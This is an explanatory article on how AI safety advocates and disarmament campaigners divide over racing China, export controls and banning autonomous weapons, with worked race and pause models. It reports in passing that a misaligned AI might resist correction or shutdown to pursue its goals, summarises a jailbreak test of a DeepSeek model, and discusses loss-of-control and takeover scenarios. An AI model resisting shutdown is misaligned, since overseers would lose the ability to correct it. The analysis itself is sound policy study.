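# AI Safety, National Security and Disarmament: The Dispute over Racing China and Banning Autonomous Weapons

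## The AI safety community and the humanitarian disarmament movement

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The humanitarian disarmament movement uses campaigns and treaties to restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Its best-known results are the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Both groups worry about machines that act without enough human control, and in 2015 prominent people from both called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The two have since divided over national security. Many people in AI safety want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China and deny it advanced chips, and they favor working with Western armed forces. Disarmament groups oppose arms races, and some oppose militarism as such. A faction within AI safety also rejects racing.

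### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and company staff whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Their central fear is loss of control. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will do in a situation its training did not cover.

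Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. One system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software as well as the professionals who do those jobs today. If its goal differed slightly from the one its makers intended, it might resist correction without any malice, because being switched off would hinder almost any goal, while money, computing power and influence would help. The more capable the system was, the harder it would be for people to stop it. Most people in the field do not treat this outcome as certain. They argue that even a modest chance of a permanent loss deserves a great deal of effort. Sceptics reply that the argument assumes a single-minded pursuit of goals that real systems may never have, and that it draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

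Many people in the AI safety community who fear losing control of AI also fear that someone will use it to make a pandemic virus, or that a dictatorship will use it to entrench its rule permanently. The fear of permanent dictatorship matters a lot in the dispute over racing China, because it makes who builds AGI first a safety issue in its own right.

Some of the community works inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Founders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke early on about the technology's dangers, and all three companies have employed safety researchers. Research institutes outside these companies include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; METR, which measures what AI models can do; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI write for governments, while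 campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI appeal to voters and legislators. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) fits more than one of these descriptions. On the page that carries Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), FLI calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff, but it is at least as well known for its public campaigns.

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a given sum or career can do the most good. The movement's largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving helped fund OpenAI during its non-profit years. In 2019, well before the current dispute, it also gave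 $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises Washington on AI and national security. Other donors have their own priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found both CSER and FLI and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of FLI's endowment came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

The AI safety community has no membership roll, elected committee or agreed list of demands, and two documents from 2023 show how far its members agreed. In March FLI published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI's website now lists 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter, but in May both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked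 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted the danger but did not endorse the pause, and general claims about what the community wants are usually untrue of someone important in it.

### The landmine model

Governments have long negotiated limits on weapons, mostly for the sake of their own security. *The Origins and Influence of Victim Assistance* presents the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as the turning point, the first in a series of treaties meant mainly to prevent and remedy human suffering. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard and at Human Rights Watch, describes the same change in *Completing the Package* as a move away from "perceived national security interests". She has written much of the movement's theory and has been one of its spokespeople, so her account shows how campaigners understand themselves.

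Campaigners and survivors typically start by documenting what a weapon does to civilians, then look for governments willing to lead, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Those governments negotiate with campaigners taking part, and they can move the talks if the usual forum blocks them. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (2023), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, treats the United Nations as one possible venue among others. The resulting treaty bans the weapon outright. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty agree to stop using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines, to clear contaminated land and to help victims.

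Great powers can stay out of such a treaty, and they usually do. China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Campaigners hope that stigma will still influence countries that don't join, and for a long time American conduct gave that hope some support. The United States made no new landmines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped the policy restricting landmines.

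Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. That leaves 162 countries bound by the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty for the length of the war, which the treaty does not allow. Landmines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

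The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, has a similar record. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) gives it 124 members, while Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* gives 112 states parties. The difference is probably a dozen countries that signed but never ratified. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any state party since 2008, but Russia and Ukraine, which have both used the weapons heavily, never joined. The members' clean record may be due partly to the treaty and partly to the absence of the states most likely to fight a large land war.

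Campaigners can still point to solid results. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide that draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The guide acknowledges that governments increasingly answer humanitarian arguments with national security ones. It advises campaigners to make a security argument too, that a ban also keeps a weapon out of an enemy's hands.

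### Stop Killer Robots

Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2012), more than 90 representatives of disarmament groups gathered in the city around that time, and their list of problems included killer robots, napalm and white phosphorus. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

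Many of the coalition's founders were veterans of the earlier bans. Human Rights Watch, the first coordinator, had helped lead the landmine and cluster munition coalitions, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, spoke at the launch. The first steering committee also included groups that wanted to abolish war, not just make it more humane. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom seeks "total and universal disarmament", and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation, want to end war as an institution.

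The campaign is now a coalition of more than 300 organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. A steering committee of twelve groups, including Amnesty International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, makes its decisions. This lets the campaign adopt and argue for a common position, which the AI safety community cannot do. The campaign is also much poorer than that community. The donors it names are the city and canton of Geneva and a Swiss umbrella foundation.

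An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human decision. For example, a soldier might release a small armed quadcopter over a town to search for people who match a stored description and fire when it finds one. The soldier does not know who will die, or exactly when and where. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its electronics. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes that an autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. A landmine has a crude version of the same property, since the victim's footstep sets it off, which helps explain why landmine campaigners took up the issue of autonomous weapons.

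At the launch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) asked for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and gave four main reasons:

- Machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians, or to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain.
- When a robot kills unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should answer for it.
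- Once one country deploys such weapons, others may feel compelled to drop their own restraint, and a robotic arms race follows.
- Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey added that an enemy could hack, jam or fool such machines. Most of these objections concern machines that understand too little, whereas the AI safety community mainly fears machines too capable to correct. Both concerns can support the same rule about human control. But a future weapon with excellent judgement would weaken the first objection listed, while leaving the fear of losing control unchanged or making it worse.

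The demands have since become more detailed. Stop Killer Robots' *Our Policies* proposes a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would ban those that do not allow meaningful human control, the campaign's standard that a person must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. A weapon fails that standard if, for instance, its users cannot limit where or for how long it operates, or if it can change its type of target mid-mission without approval. The treaty would also ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, even under human control, because the campaign holds that sorting human beings by sensor reduces them to objects. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules requiring users to understand both the system and the place where they use it. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably be permitted.

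The ban on targeting people is the hardest part to win support for. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) welcomed the draft that governments had produced in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum where they discuss autonomous weapons, but objected that it left out anti-personnel systems. In November 2026 the CCW's members gave their experts two more years for talks but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

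### The 2015 open letter

For a while the two movements worked on this together. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons. Russell had the idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the letter, hosted it and verified the signatures. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed, by Tegmark's count. FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) now lists a total of 34,378 signatures.

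Several of the best-known signatories came from the AI safety community. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) named two of the centre's founders, Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price, and three of its advisers: Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. The disarmament campaigners welcomed the call the same day.

The letter's signatories warned mainly of an arms race, in which rivals keep adding weapons because the other side does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. If any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, they wrote, a global race was "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so every army could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and warlords would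 sooner or later buy them on the black market. By this reasoning, a lead is worth little because it cannot last. Frontier AI differs in that training it takes large numbers of advanced chips, which very few firms can make.

Fear, as well as ambition, can start an arms race. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and arm in turn. A country may build missile defences only to protect its cities, but if its rival fears that the country could strike first and use them to block retaliation, the rival builds more missiles. The campaign's 2013 warning about countries "compelled to abandon policies of restraint" describes much the same mechanism.

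The alliance rested on limited agreement. The letter did not mention AGI or China. It asked for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which is narrower than what Stop Killer Robots wants now, and its signatories said that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways. A signatory could later sell software to an army without contradicting the letter. In a 2019 statement to the CCW, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,500 AI experts who had supported a treaty in various letters, and named Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had just won the Turing Award. Bengio and Hinton have since become leading voices on the danger of losing control of AI, which LeCun has dismissed, but their agreement about weapons never depended on a shared view of that danger.

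### Three questions

The present dispute comes down to three questions, and people in AI safety disagree with one another about all of them.

**Should the United States, or a group of democracies, seek a lead in advanced AI?** Supporters think that someone will build AGI regardless, and that a leader with time to spare can use some of it for safety. Opponents, including FLI, which now campaigns against a race to AGI, think that seeking a lead is why everyone is short of time.

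People who fear AI disagree about whether to supply armed forces with it. Some see a duty to help democracies defend themselves, with limits on what the systems may do. Others would refuse to supply it for particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and some disarmament groups would reject military AI altogether.

Export controls do not need China's agreement, which is much of their appeal to people who expect Beijing to cheat on a deal or refuse one. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs governments that distrust one another to accept the same limits. Failing that, it needs enough other governments to go ahead without them and hope that stigma against the weapons spreads.

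## The argument that an American or allied lead makes AI safer

The case for a lead combines four claims: advanced AI will arrive soon, whatever any one country decides; whoever controls it will have decisive power over everyone else; an authoritarian government would use that power worse than a democracy would; and a country that is well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe, which is much harder with a rival close behind. Many people in Washington want to beat China at AI without worrying much about losing control of it. They don't need the fourth claim, but for someone in AI safety, most of the argument depends on it.

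### From fast progress to a safety margin

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has publicly defended all four claims. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. His evidence is that models have improved steadily for a decade as companies added computing power, and that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic expects such systems to exist by 2028.

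Amodei also thinks that nobody can stop the development of powerful AI. He argues that the recipe is so simple that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies gave up, and that nobody has a way to enforce a promise to stop. The rest of the case depends heavily on this point, because if governments could verify a halt, they would have an option besides winning or losing the race.

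To show how much power AI could give a country, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. If one country's armed forces controlled them and no other country had an equivalent, he writes, fighting that country would be like a war between mice and humans. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because the AI could perhaps track submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Defending against drones or hacking would require comparable AI. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.

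The step from better AI to military domination is probably the easiest to doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances are left out of the argument. Amodei concedes in his own definition of powerful AI that the physical world may slow it down. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that one side could gain a permanent lead.

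Amodei makes a stronger case about what dictators would do with the technology. They have always needed police and soldiers, some of whom refuse the worst orders. AI that reads everyone's messages and steers armed drones would free dictators from depending on those people. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democratic governments as the next danger and also lists AI companies, so he wants to arm democracies only within limits. But this comparison between governments assumes that the winner stays in control of its AI, and which country wins hardly matters if it doesn't.

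Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. One remedy, meant to create a safety margin, is for democracies to refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei argues that this would give democracies a buffer of a few years, and that they could use part of it to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 it estimated the actual lead at several months or more, and called such estimates uncertain.

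Anthropic expects that if neither side has a clear lead, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When an American government centre tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to prefer an American leader to a Chinese one, but they don't show whether American companies become more careful as their lead grows, which the safety argument requires.

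### What the leader would do with its advantage

Amodei's best-known plan predates this safety argument. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy, which he calls the carrot. He compares the carrot with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under the plan, more countries would join until the isolated adversaries preferred accepting the same bargain to competing with a superior foe.

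When Amodei proposed the entente, he gave two reasons why democracies should be ahead: to avoid being overpowered, and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. A third reason, buying time to make AI safe, became prominent in his 2026 essay. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the whole plan. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that it would harm American security too, because it sets off what he calls a suicide race. Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, so long as the United States keeps its lead.

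Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American or allied lead included safety from the start. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. On 4 June that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essay forecasts AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, or vastly superhuman AI, about a year later. Kannegieter (2024) replied in *Lawfare* that claims that such AI is imminent rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

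Aschenbrenner illustrates the military stakes with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with much better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and suffered few losses. He expects superintelligence to open a wider gap. He argues that a two-year lead over China would leave room to deal with safety, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He thinks the lead is easy to lose, because a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit on a set of hard drives, and a spy who copied them would wipe out years of advantage at once. So he wants the companies to guard their secrets against foreign governments, and he expects Washington to take charge of the work. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he argues, it should offer China a deal, partly to keep Beijing from trying to sabotage the American project in desperation.

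Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund named after his essay, which manages more than $1.5 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the essay's forecasts and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security as the stakes became obvious, but the US government loosened its export controls. This matters for the safety argument because how long a lead lasts depends on the policies that protect it.

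### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises the idea that a lead makes AI safer. It models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

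Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is then its chance of success, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the follower. If it stays behind, it gets the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value it puts on that success, or s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes only if

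s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to s = Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake, and it has no reason to take fewer. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Raising the lead to 0.6 cuts the risk to 40%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk drops to 50%. In this last case, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, because staying behind is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 and overtaking means accepting a safety level just under 0.3.

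Because the risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, halving the enmity reduces it as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead but sours relations can therefore increase the risk. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk rises from 50% to 62.5%.

The paper assigns every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects the inequality above. If the United States leads, the inequality therefore depends on how much Beijing would hate an American victory, not on how much Washington would hate a Chinese one. Amodei's carrot would help by making second place more bearable. His stick would probably do the opposite, since few governments would happily live under a rival's permanent military superiority.

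The formula also describes the best case. If the follower has cut its precautions further than makes sense, the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, and neither team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. Capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ = 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

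| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to finish first against more competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

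Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Cutting corners then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and it adds danger in every case where the team would have won anyway. Two teams that know they are nearly level have much more to gain from cutting corners. Knowing who is ahead lets a leader with a wide margin take more care, but on average that does not make up for the added danger in close races. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge secret when enmity is high, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

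This complicates the lead strategy. Its supporters want a leader that knows it has time to spare, but AI companies publish test scores with nearly every new model, so everyone will also know if the gap is narrow.

### Whether a leader would spend its margin

The leader in the model always uses its lead to be safer, because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and gains nothing by finishing early as long as it finishes first. A real company earns money from each release and can only guess how far behind its rivals are. It also may not know which precautions work, whereas in the model any team willing to make the trade-off can be completely safe.

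Laboratories within a country also compete with each other. The leading laboratory can take only the precautions that its lead over the second allows, and both may be American. A two-year lead over China would then do little to stop them from racing each other. Amodei recognizes this problem and wants common rules, from regulation and industry standards, to restrain companies in democracies. He says American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals.

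Since then, the heads of two leading AI companies have said they would like to use some of the US lead to slow down, while President Trump wants to keep all of it. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, a leader should save its margin for late in the race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to slow its pace, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump disagreed, because he thinks the United States cannot risk losing its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins".

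The model is too pessimistic because it omits some factors. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI work. Customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes their files, so making it more reliable also makes it more competitive. Another reader asked how adding a government regulator would change the model. A regulator that held every team to the same minimum safety standard would remove much of the incentive to neglect safety, though no regulator has that authority over both American and Chinese companies.

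The model also leaves out war. A follower in the model can only hurry or accept defeat, but a real government could attack the leader's project. The reference article *AI race* notes that a race between governments, rather than firms, could make conflict between great powers more likely.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They consider a country that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. The country has a strong reason to wreck the project before it is finished, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system.

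*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state might first spy on a rival's project, then secretly tamper with the training of a model, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Because each government expects this response, none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence. The paper argues that this deterrence already exists in rough form. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments say clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect some of what goes on inside. It also recommends that the United States stay competitive, for instance by making more of its own AI chips, and keep advanced AI out of terrorists' hands.

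Yet they advise against a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and might sabotage it. The same objection applies to the entente, since a coalition that openly sought military superiority through AI would give its adversaries a strong reason to strike first. On the other hand, a follower that can stop the leader's project no longer has to cut its own precautions to avoid defeat, which removes the main source of danger in the racing model.

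Critics doubt that a government could monitor a rival's AI progress well enough to make the threat work. Satellites can spot a data centre but not a breakthrough in software, and a state that waits for proof may act too late. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the catastrophe that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the idea against such objections later in 2025. His co-author Wang, meanwhile, joined Meta in June 2025 to lead its work on superintelligence. Schmidt, the other co-author, wrote with the analyst Selina Xu that August, warning that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could let China get ahead in putting ordinary AI to use.

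Whether a lead makes AI safer depends largely on how the leader responds to the threat of sabotage. It might slow down and let inspectors in, as the authors hope, or it might hide its data centres and try to finish before anyone can stop it. In the second case, it would have no time to spare for safety, however far ahead it was.

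## Opponents of racing within the AI safety community

Opponents of racing expect the leader in an AI race to hurry rather than slow down. Some think winning would be no better than losing, because nobody could control what the winner had built. Others warn that competing could start a war before anyone finished the race. Opponents also disagree about what to do instead, with proposals including national safety standards, a deal between the United States and China, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

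### The suicide race

Tegmark made the best-known case against the entente, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He considers the AGI race a suicide race because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners.

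Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns whether AGI can be controlled. Companies mainly train their models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a plan would have no reason to hide it, because even if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AGI to be under control. When one reader sketched a plan, Tegmark replied that it contained no proofs and put no numerical limit on the risk.

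Tegmark proposes "tool AI" in place of the entente, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Companies could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards. Anyone who wanted to release AGI would first have to show with numbers that it was controllable, just as makers of jet engines have to show that their engines' failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour of flight. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, as both already do for medicines and aircraft.

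Supporters of a lead can best reply that Tegmark's conclusion depends on two estimates. He thinks that whoever builds AGI soon will probably lose control of it, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the danger but expect to avoid it. He also thinks China would stop out of self-interest. If China kept going, an American halt would not prevent the catastrophe, and if the Chinese system turned out to be controllable, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the related point that governments may race even when catastrophe is likely, because defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them.

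Tegmark can answer that a government that believed it would lose control of AGI would gain nothing by building it, whatever its rival did. This argument is convincing if the chance of losing control is 90%, but much less so if it is 10%. His alternative, tool AI, has a related weakness. He defines it as AI that people can control, which doesn't settle which systems qualify, and a capable enough coding assistant could help someone build AGI.

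### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, also called that a suicide race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object to such a project without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They ask what a race would be like if the two assumptions that make racing attractive were true: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

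A race to superintelligence would probably turn violent, because rivals would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely because the data centres and their power supply are so hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win, which means they would be close behind and the leader would have no margin for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the work have more reason to bomb the project.

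A country that avoided war would still have to control its superintelligence. Its advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for other countries to catch up, which would also leave researchers the least time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous for a democracy, because the few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and police.

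Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.)

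If a country thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Because this threshold is low, even quite unreliable inspections could make an agreement work.

But the threshold depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be at least 50% sure that the other wouldn't race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance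 as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the 20%, so the argument depends heavily on whether governments can check that a rival has stopped.

Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States and China could reach a stable agreement. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) quotes him on hopes for a safety treaty: "This seems fanciful to me." He argues that a small head start might be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break out of the deal. Katzke and Futerman reply that breaking out would require enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. They admit that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

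Supporters of an American lead can also say that they don't want a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so their argument counts more against Aschenbrenner's government project than against selling China fewer chips. But they doubt that any lead would last. They point out in a shorter article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

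### When a pause is in a country's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much a country would have to fear losing control before it chose to pause. Two of the seven authors work at FLI, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that builds superintelligence safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. With W = 1, the loser gets nothing. Losing control harms both countries by an amount C. A country that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of disaster if it wins.

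Let L be a country's chance of losing when both countries behave the same way, and let σ stand for the uncertainty of the technology. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1.

These formulas give the following minimum values of C:

| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
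|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any | 1.4 |
| Follower behind by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty and a smaller prize both make pausing easier.

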